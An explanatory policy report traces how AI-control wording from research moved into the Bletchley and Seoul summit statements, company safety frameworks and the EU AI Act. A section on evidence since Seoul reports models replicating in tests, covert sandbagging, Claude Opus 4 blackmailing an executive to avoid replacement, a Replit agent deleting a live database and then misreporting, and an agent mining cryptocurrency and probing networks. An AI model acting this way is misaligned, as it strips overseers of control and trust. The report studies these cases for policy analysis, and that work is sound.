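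Other industries have solved versions of this problem. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussions in Paris, gives the example of American aviation rules, under which the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work towards such a number because they have long records of how parts fail. Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has many uses, so there are few past incidents to count. Others replied that nuclear power was new too when people began discussing thresholds for it. This seems a fair reply, but it is a better reason to start the work than to expect an answer within nine months.

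Evading oversight may be an especially difficult case. The same discussion contrasted cybercrime, an established problem, with risks from autonomous AI, for which there is less evidence. A threshold based only on capability would also omit propensity, the other half of the Seoul phrase. Schuett and colleagues included a statement that capability thresholds should rely more on propensities as AI systems improve, which suggests that propensity was then something experts might add later.

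### What did the companies do instead?

On 21 May 2024, the day before ministers agreed their statement, sixteen companies made their own safety commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also committed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

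The companies' promise was more definite than the governments' because they were to publish finished thresholds by the same deadline, while the ministers hoped only to have proposals. The companies' commitments remain voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company can change its thresholds if it explains the change publicly. The signatories include Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although China did not join the ministers' statement.

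The commitments do not specify which severe risks a framework must cover and never mention evading oversight, so companies could decide for themselves what to do about it. The UK government added further organisations to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page in February 2025, and by December of that year 20 had joined. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, showed that 12 of the 20 had published frameworks and six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. METR placed IBM and Samsung between these two groups because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI on its devices.

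Those 12 frameworks cover the weapons risks in the Seoul statement much more often than the risk of evading oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers that each one covers. Eleven cover biological weapons in some form. Only four, those of Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI, name loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication as a category. Microsoft's has a similar category, "advanced autonomy". Naver's framework names loss of control but is one of three without capability thresholds.

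The count is a bit unfair to OpenAI. Its 2025 framework lists autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as research topics, which nearly matches the Seoul list, but sets no thresholds for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon also cover AI systems that automate AI research. Such automation could make oversight harder, though a model might do the research while following instructions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of leading companies by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It still called the frameworks weak because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear rule about who decides.

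The most demanding promise, not to develop a model if its risks stay too high, is also under pressure. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse changes in the revised policy.

### What do the Paris and New Delhi texts say about control?

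The summits after Seoul produced texts with more supporters and nothing on models that evade oversight.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Control or oversight of AI systems | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Issues of control"; a mention of human oversight | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Evading oversight as a potential severe risk | An ambition to develop proposals |
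| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 85 countries and the EU | None | None |

The Paris text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, commends the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes it as building on both summits. But the text does not mention the unfinished work on thresholds. A separate Paris declaration dealt with human control over AI in weapons, specifically who decides to use force.

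In a RUSI commentary on the summit, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the main programme had no place for them. The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the statement. Britain complained that it did not address "harder questions around national security", while the American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety.

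Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* argued that the summit's 799-word statement did almost nothing to make AI safer, while eTrade for all published an argument that the move away from Bletchley's focus on risk had brought some needed clarity. Countries with little prospect of building a frontier model may well care more about access to AI than about whether someone else's model evades oversight. But W3 had named Paris as the meeting governments would prepare for, and a change of theme does not explain why they dropped the task without comment.

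The AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a declaration in New Delhi that goes further in the same direction. Its "Secure and Trusted AI" passage recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and notes a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries may choose to use. It does not mention control, human oversight, alignment or thresholds. One official Indian copy lists 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund, but Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 endorsements.

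The Seoul statement is therefore the only one of the four summit texts that describes models evading oversight. If a legislator borrowed that idea from a summit, it must have been the Seoul summit.

### What evidence has there been since Seoul?

Of the three examples in the Seoul statement, evaluators have found replication the easiest to measure. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides autonomous replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of 20 on the hardest versions. *RepliBench* concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

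The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success rates on its replication tests at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025, but reported that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously. These results illustrate why the ministers mentioned capability and propensity separately. The tests took place under controlled conditions, and outside them a model would have to complete many of these tasks in a row without anyone noticing.

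Deception is harder to measure, and the figures vary widely with the setup. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of cases, and in 0.4% after special training, though some of the improvement may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic experiment also from 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs when it faced replacement. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure doesn't reliably show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

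Incidents outside such experiments show that models can act without permission, though their causes are often unclear. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. This may have been deception, but it could equally have been a mistake followed by the kind of false statement that language models often make.

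A case reported at the turn of 2026 is closer to the Seoul paragraph. In *Let It Flow*, researchers working with Alibaba described how an agent called ROME had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency during training and had tried to reach parts of the network it had no reason to use. Nobody had told it to do either. A firewall flagged the activity, so this part of the oversight worked, but the researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem. They concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of training. ROME did not replicate itself.

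In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, described a further problem that affects most of these measurements. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators can miss dangerous behaviour before a model's release. Capability tests are less affected, provided the model performs as well as it can. A reassuring result on a propensity test may show only that the model detected the test.

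## Were these phrases new when governments adopted them?

Most of the phrases were not new. By the end of July 2023, three months before Bletchley, researchers had published nearly all the vocabulary in the two summit passages, and some of it was already in official documents. The dates here are for the earliest known uses, so an older paper or memo could make any of them earlier.

### Alignment with human intent

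The Bletchley phrase goes back to a practical problem in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying to earn a numerical reward, and somebody has to write the rule for awarding it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out that writing this rule is difficult partly because users often understand only implicitly what they want. They defined the "agent alignment problem" as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and proposed that the system learn the reward by interacting with the user.

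Jan Leike later moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and co-wrote a paper whose wording is even closer to the Declaration's. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ended their abstract by calling their method promising for "aligning language models with human intent". They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and to rank answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 model, then trained the model to produce answers that people like the contractors would prefer. Evaluators preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

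The problems these researchers wanted to fix were much milder than losing control. Ouyang and colleagues gave making up facts, writing toxic text and not following instructions as examples of "unintended behaviors". They also specified that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general. The Bletchley Declaration applies the phrase to "issues of control" at the frontier of AI without specifying whose intent is meant.

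British officials were using similar language weeks before the October draft. The UK government first published its introduction to the summit on 25 September 2023, so the passage about systems "aligned with our values and intentions" was probably public by then. Its later announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes AI that might act "in a way that does not align with our intentions or values". The Declaration kept the reference to intentions but not the one to values. The omission may have been deliberate, because 28 governments with very different politics would have struggled to say whose values they meant.

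The other half of the Bletchley sentence also has a research precedent. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), first released in July, refers to large-scale harm "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". The Declaration also uses "intentional misuse", but has "unintended issues of control" instead of "accident".

### Deception, manipulation and propensity

The main research source for the Seoul vocabulary seems to be *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), a paper by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes. The paper proposed that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has "the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities", which it treated as a question of alignment.

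Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities in a table, including deception, "persuasion & manipulation" and "self-proliferation". The last covers a model that breaks out of the computer it runs on, earns money, rents computing power or copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. The paper also contains the phrase that ministers used a year later. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that some capabilities would help "a misaligned AI system evading human oversight". Their example was situational awareness, such as a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it. They cited a 2022 paper by Ngo and colleagues on this point, so the idea is at least a little older.

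The Seoul ministers changed the relationship between capability and propensity by writing "capability *or* propensity", so either one is enough. Anderljung and colleagues had joined the two with "and", warning about future systems with "the ability and the propensity to deceive their users". According to Shevlane and colleagues, extreme harm requires a dangerous capability and either a person who misuses it or a misaligned model that applies it unprompted. They did recommend treating a sufficiently capable model as highly dangerous before anyone knew its propensities, which is close to the capability half of the Seoul wording.

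"Safeguard circumvention" has a less direct history. Anderljung and colleagues used "circumvention of safeguards" for what can happen when a model spreads beyond its developer's control. The G7 code of conduct, discussed below, refers to "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". In such documents, "AI actors" normally means people and organisations. In the Seoul statement, the phrase refers to circumvention by the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues had described that behaviour under a different name, as a model exploiting weaknesses in the systems that monitor it.

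### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Unlike the other terms, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) has a clear origin. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the first public report from ARC Evals, introduced it for an AI agent's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar problems "in the wild". ARC Evals was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and later became the independent organisation METR.

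Researchers had defined autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) before Bletchley. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from October, describes the ARC Evals project and its definition of ARA, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. A widely used online copy is from December 2023, after Bletchley, which could wrongly suggest that British officials used the term before researchers did.

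The researchers built four agents by connecting Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 to programs that let the models run code and browse the internet. They gave the agents 12 tasks, ranging from finding information in a file to retraining an open-source language model. An agent that failed more than a few of them was unlikely to be capable of ARA. ARC Evals reported that its agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on harder ones.

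One hard task was to obtain a student's university password by sending a phishing email. A volunteer played the victim, and the researchers stopped the agents from emailing outsiders or putting websites online. The GPT-4 agent researched another person with the victim's name, designed an unconvincing login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. More worryingly, the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had adjusted it to be helpful and harmless and not to replicate.

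Kinniment and colleagues, then, treated ARA as something a model was able to do, with or without permission. The agents in their tests were following instructions, usually with a researcher watching. The ministers in Seoul added the limit "without explicit human approval or permission".

ARA is also broader than self-replication, though people often treat the two as the same. A model that copies its files to another folder and runs the copy has replicated itself, but it hasn't obtained money for a server or dealt with anyone trying to stop it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents, describes the ARC Evals tests of acquiring resources and replicating, then cites later work as confirming that 11 of 32 systems "already possess this capability". That later work probably tested only copying, in which case it does not show that the 11 systems could keep themselves running on the open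 internet.

### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 group of large industrial democracies issued a voluntary code for AI developers on 30 October 2023, two days before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). In the code, the G7 asks developers to test for dangers including those from "models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*).

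The G7 took most of this from an American document. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" among the risks the companies should give significant attention to.

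That match alone would be suggestive, but the two lists also follow the same order: weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. In the item on hacking, both include an odd aside, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications", which two drafters are unlikely to have written separately. This is verbatim reuse by the standard set out earlier, and neither summit was involved. The G7 added the words about training other models, along with new items on democratic values and chain reactions.

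The companies may have supplied the idea of self-replication. ARC Evals had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had already reported some of the group's early results in its GPT-4 system card. But no public record seems to show who wrote the White House list.

The G7 wording is an unlikely source for the Seoul statement. It does not use the term ARA or mention evading oversight, and it covers any self-copying, even when an operator has approved it. It also includes the training of other models, which the Seoul ministers left out.

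### The control-evasion clause in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives three examples of such threats: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and, in section 3(k)(iii), "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

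The obvious reading is that the model does the evading, but "permitting" also fits a person who uses a model to hide from regulators. The Seoul ministers removed this ambiguity by writing about a model's own capability or propensity to evade oversight.

The clause closely resembles an item in Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities, "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". "Obfuscation" is an unusual word in this context, and most editors would shorten the awkward phrase "through means of". The paper lists weapons made by non-experts, disinformation, cyberattacks and evading control. The order lists the same items in the same sequence, except that it omits disinformation.

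This is probably near-verbatim reuse, either of the paper or of a text by some of the same people. The paper has been through more than one version, so its authors could have adjusted the list after reading the order. That seems unlikely, because evading human control is one of their main examples from the introduction onwards. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) also wrote to the White House science office on 7 July 2023, in *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. The letter shows that the White House had a way of hearing about the research, but it doesn't prove that anyone there copied from the paper.

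The clause had little effect by itself because it was only part of a definition. The duties were in section 4.2, which required companies to report on their models, including any tests relating to self-replication or propagation. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, those duties applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company could therefore work out whether it had to report by counting operations, without assessing whether its model could evade human control or oversight. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

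The clause also has some bearing on who softened the Bletchley draft. The American government had referred to the evasion of human control in its own executive order two days before the declaration, so it can't have thought the idea too strange for an official document. It might still have objected to similar words in an international declaration.

### Which phrases did the summits coin?

| Phrase or idea | Earliest known research use | Earliest known official use | Summit text |
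|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human intent | "The user's intentions": Leike and colleagues, November 2018; "human intent": Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | "Our values and intentions": British summit introduction, 25 September 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 |
| "Unintended issues of control" | None known | "Issues of control": draft declaration, 16 October 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 |
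| Evading human oversight | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | Seoul, 22 May 2024 |
| Capability and propensity | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Ability and disposition: British discussion paper, 25 October 2023 | Seoul, 22 May 2024 |
| Manipulation and deception | Separate entries: Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Manipulation: British discussion paper, 25 October 2023; deception: Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | Seoul, 22 May 2024 |
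| Models that copy themselves | "Self-proliferation": Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | "Self-replicate": White House, 21 July 2023 | Seoul, as part of ARA |
| "Autonomous replication and adaptation" | Kinniment and colleagues, July 2023 | British discussion paper, 25 October 2023 | Seoul, 22 May 2024 |
| "Safeguard circumvention" by a model | The behaviour but not the name: Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | None known | Seoul, 22 May 2024 |
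| "Without explicit human approval or permission" | None known in this context | None known in this context | Seoul, 22 May 2024 |

The Bletchley negotiators seem to have coined "unintended issues of control", and the full phrase, which joins it to alignment with human intent, has no known earlier use. The Seoul ministers seem to have been the first to use the approval clause to limit replication, and they probably coined the exact combination "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Both groups took their other phrases from earlier use, sometimes giving them a new meaning.

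A later law that contains the full Bletchley phrase almost certainly took it from the Declaration or from something quoting it. Replication "without explicit human approval" would be fairly good evidence that a law drew on the Seoul statement, but a careful drafter could think of that limit independently. "Evade human oversight", "deception" and "autonomous replication" are much weaker evidence, because a legislator's staff could have found all of them in research papers that were public months before the Seoul summit.

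### Where did the Seoul wording come from?

Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control both came more than six months before the Seoul statement, so either was early enough to be its source.

The order may be a source of the Seoul wording, since American officials had a part in both texts and both connect evading oversight with deception. But the Seoul paragraph doesn't use "control" or the order's most distinctive word, "obfuscation", and the order doesn't mention propensity.

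The roundtable summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) is closer to the ministers' wording. Its phrase "substantially evade human oversight and control" uses the verb "evade" and puts oversight before control, as the ministers did. It also mentions systems that people have "misaligned" or "misused", and the ministers wrote of "misuse or misalignment" in their next sentence. Britain had chaired Bletchley and co-chaired Seoul, so its officials would have had the summary available.

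The summary does not mention replication, however. The most likely British source for that is the UK government's October discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, which uses ARC Evals' full term and discusses manipulation and a system's disposition to reduce human control. Its expert reviewers included Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio. Both had worked on the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and Christiano also co-wrote the ARC Evals report and the OpenAI paper on human intent. Officials therefore had direct access to people who had helped develop this vocabulary, although reviewers do not necessarily choose a paper's wording.

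The most plausible explanation is that British officials took most of the Seoul wording from their Bletchley papers, which drew on research from earlier in 2023. This is an inference from the similar wording and Britain's role at both summits. The drafters could also have used the research directly, or adapted the American clause and borrowed the rest. No draft of paragraph 1.4 seems to be public, so similar wording is the only evidence linking the order and the roundtable to Seoul.

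## Which words of the Bletchley Declaration are in the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, shares one phrase about control with the Bletchley Declaration: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Legislators put it in recital 110, which explains the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. It does not appear in the articles, which contain the Act's duties.

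The EU AI Act repeats 14 words of the Bletchley Declaration verbatim: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase has no known use before the Declaration, and it was in the draft Act five weeks afterwards. The EU had also joined the Declaration, so its officials were reusing wording that the EU had already accepted.

### Where the rest of the sentence comes from

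In the UK Government's copy of the Declaration, the phrase follows the words "Substantial risks may arise from". The European Commission's *Recital 110* introduces it less directly, with "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to". The legislators made clear that the list came from international texts but did not name them, so readers have to work out which ones.

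The sentence continues with seven more items, and all of them match the G7 code of conduct.

| Item in recital 110 | Bletchley Declaration | G7 code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse or unintended issues of control | Identical | No match |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Names biotechnology as an area of concern | Nearly identical |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Names cybersecurity as an area of concern | Nearly identical |
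| Interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | No match | Nearly identical |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | No match | Identical |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Names bias mitigation in a general list | Similar, in a different order |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values | Names disinformation and privacy separately | Similar, in a different order |
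| One event that sets off a chain reaction | No match | Identical |

Officials seem to have taken the G7 list, kept its order and put the Bletchley phrase at the top. They even copied an error from the G7 code, the missing comma after "design" in its reference to weapons "development, design acquisition, or use". They introduced another error when they rephrased the item on hacking, and the Act still contains the ungrammatical words "the ways in vulnerability discovery".

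The combined list is a little muddled. The Bletchley Declaration treated misuse and problems of control as the two broad ways in which frontier AI could become dangerous, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas where this might happen. The recital puts the two broad categories together as one item in a list of eight. It lists self-replication separately, four items further down, although a model copying itself is also a problem of control.

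The legislators copied the Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control", which doesn't cover agents deliberately built to escape control. This gap hardly matters in the Act, because the same item includes "intentional misuse" and the words on self-replication apply regardless of anyone's intention.

### When did the phrase enter the draft?

The earliest known version of the sentence is in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which has the date 6 December 2023 in its file name. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), from 28 November, has an earlier draft of the rules for general-purpose models without the sentence, so officials probably added it in the eight days between the two. The Commission's paper is a fourth version that marks changes from the second, so an intermediate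 version may have had the sentence slightly earlier.

Press reports support the date. On 7 December, *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) described a leaked compromise proposal that Reuters had seen. The same day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed Euractiv's account of a compromise document with the same computing threshold as the Commission's paper, a tenth of the threshold in the November draft.

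The relevant sentence in the Commission's paper reads "international approaches such have so far identified". The stray "such" may be left over from "such as" followed by the names of the texts, which would mean that somebody removed an explicit reference to Bletchley, the G7 or both. It could equally be a typing mistake.

*AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a copy of a later draft circulated by the Austrian law firm Schönherr, labels the recital "Text Origin: GSC". GSC presumably means the General Secretariat of the Council, the body that represents EU governments. The label probably records who entered the text into the shared draft, not who wrote it, because the Commission's paper is more than six weeks older.

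The sentence changed little after that. The January drafts still had "devote attention", a phrase the G7 also used, which became "pay attention" in the final Act. The recital has stayed the same since the Act was adopted, according to *Recital 110*, a page by Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance services.

None of the Act's wording comes from the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council adopted it on 21 May (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Ministers agreed their statement in Seoul the next day. Both texts mention models that copy themselves, but the wording in the Act's recital came from the G7 code.

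### Two other passages that look borrowed

One passage on human oversight sounds like the Seoul statement but was written long before either summit. In the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), it says that high-risk AI systems should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The Commission had already used those words in its original proposal of April 2021. The passage is also about systems for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or policing, and not about frontier models in general.

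The other passage could well be connected to Bletchley. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models built for general use. The Declaration describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU definition was in the Council of the European Union's draft by 28 November, four weeks after the summit.

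This match is weaker evidence than the one in recital 110. The British government had used almost the same definition of frontier AI in its October discussion paper, so EU officials could have found it there. Two people describing the leading models in a fast-moving field might also both write "match or exceed". But the match matters more in law, because the EU put these words in an article and uses them to decide which models face extra duties. If the definition did come from Bletchley, the Declaration's description of frontier AI has had more direct legal effect than its warning about control.

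### From the recital to a legal duty

The Act imposes its strictest rules for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), a copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's December draft required both. The "or" in the final text makes it easier to include a dangerous model that has few customers.

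The Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention control, but recital 110 does. If a model resisted being shut down during a test and its provider argued that this was an engineering fault of no concern to the public, the Commission could cite the recital to show that legislators had problems of control in mind when they wrote about systemic risk. It would still have to show that the risk met the rest of the definition.

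Which companies have these duties depends on their models' capabilities or impact, not on the borrowed phrase. According to the Council of the European Union's text, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but recital 110 makes that harder because the provider would have to address control as well as weapons and hacking.

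Once a model is in this category, its provider has four main duties under Article 55 of the final text, which the Council of the European Union (2024) adopted:

- evaluate the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

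The second duty matters most for loss of control, because it requires the provider to act on any risk that counts as systemic. The duty to report serious incidents helps less, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition probably would not cover a case where a model evaded oversight for a week but harmed nobody.

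### What does the code of practice add?

Article 55 is short and doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk. The Act leaves this to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has to show this in another adequate way.

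The code's chapter on safety and security lists four risks that every signatory to the chapter must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include "misalignment with human intent or values", self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

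| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | "Issues of control" | A model evades human oversight | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Alignment | With human intent | "Misalignment", with no further detail | With human intent or values |
| Self-replication | Not mentioned | Covered, unless a human explicitly approved it | Covered, with no exception for approval |
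| Deception | Deceptive content only | By the model | By the model |
| Power-seeking | In the October draft but not the final text | Not mentioned | Covered |

The code's definition keeps the Bletchley idea of alignment with human intent, but misalignment is now one possible cause of losing control, whereas alignment described the whole problem in the Declaration. The definition also includes "values", which the Declaration left out. "Misalignment with human intent" appears again, on its own, in the code's list of model propensities that can give rise to systemic risk.

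The code has no equivalent of "unintended", so its definition also covers an agent built to escape.

Recital 110 already included self-replication, which came from the G7, but the code lists it under loss of control, where it fits better. Deception by a model is new, since the closest the recital comes is the risk of disinformation. Power-seeking is the most surprising addition, because negotiators had cut it from the Bletchley draft less than two years before it appeared in the code, which companies use to comply with EU law.

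### Did the code borrow from Seoul?

The code's drafters could have used the Seoul statement, which was more than a year old when they finished. They also had a legal reason to look at it, because Article 56 of the Act requires codes of practice to take "international approaches" into account. Digital Watch's copy of an earlier version, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, shows that they thought such approaches had informed their work.

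Some of the code's wording also matches the ministerial statement. The code lists "capabilities to evade human oversight" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it separates a model's capabilities from its propensities, as the ministers did. But researchers had published all of these terms in 2023, and some of those researchers helped to write the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of its working groups and Markus Anderljung was vice-chair of another. They already knew the terms, so the shared wording doesn't show that the code drew on the ministerial statement.

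The code has nothing like the Seoul clause about human approval for replication, so the two texts are best classed as parallel wording.

The code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk for loss of control, as for the other three risks, and to decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may also use propensities. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead, which could mean delaying a release. Each company writes its own tiers, so the EU hasn't produced the shared thresholds that the Seoul ministers hoped to propose.

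### How much force does the borrowed phrase have?

A sceptic would say that recital 110 has very little effect. A recital cannot create a duty, so a company could comply fully with the Act without reading this one. It records only that others have seen a "need to pay attention" to some risks, and it lists issues of control alongside bias and chain reactions without indicating which matters most.

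The usual reply is that the code of practice and the Commission's powers now require companies to act on that attention. A signatory can't argue that loss of control is too speculative to assess, because the code already treats it as a systemic risk. A company that hasn't signed is in a similar position in practice. If its risk assessment left out loss of control, the Commission would probably ask why, and could cite both the recital and the code.

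This is a good argument for taking loss of control seriously as a matter of EU law, but a less convincing one for the influence of the Bletchley phrase, because it rests mostly on Article 55 and the code. If the Commission had left the phrase out in December 2023, the drafters of the code would probably still have included loss of control. The recital would still have mentioned self-replication, and people like Bengio would probably not have overlooked the subject.

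The phrase "issues of control" makes the code easier to defend. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code went far beyond the scope of the Act. He didn't single out loss of control, but if he had, the drafters could have pointed to the recital in which Parliament and the Council linked such issues to systemic risk. Without that phrase, they would have had to argue from the general definition of systemic risk and a few words about self-replication.

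Gstrein and colleagues argued in 2024 that the Act's success would depend on effective enforcement. The Commission has had its full powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Providers' duties began a year earlier, but legislators had ruled out fines for the first year. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act but not for breaching the code, although it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

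The amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. By early October 2026, there seemed to be no public record of a fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. That isn't surprising after two months, since the Commission must first send a provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. According to the Council of the European Union's summary, providers also have two extra years, until August 2027, to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

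## Did American state and federal lawmakers take their wording from the summits?

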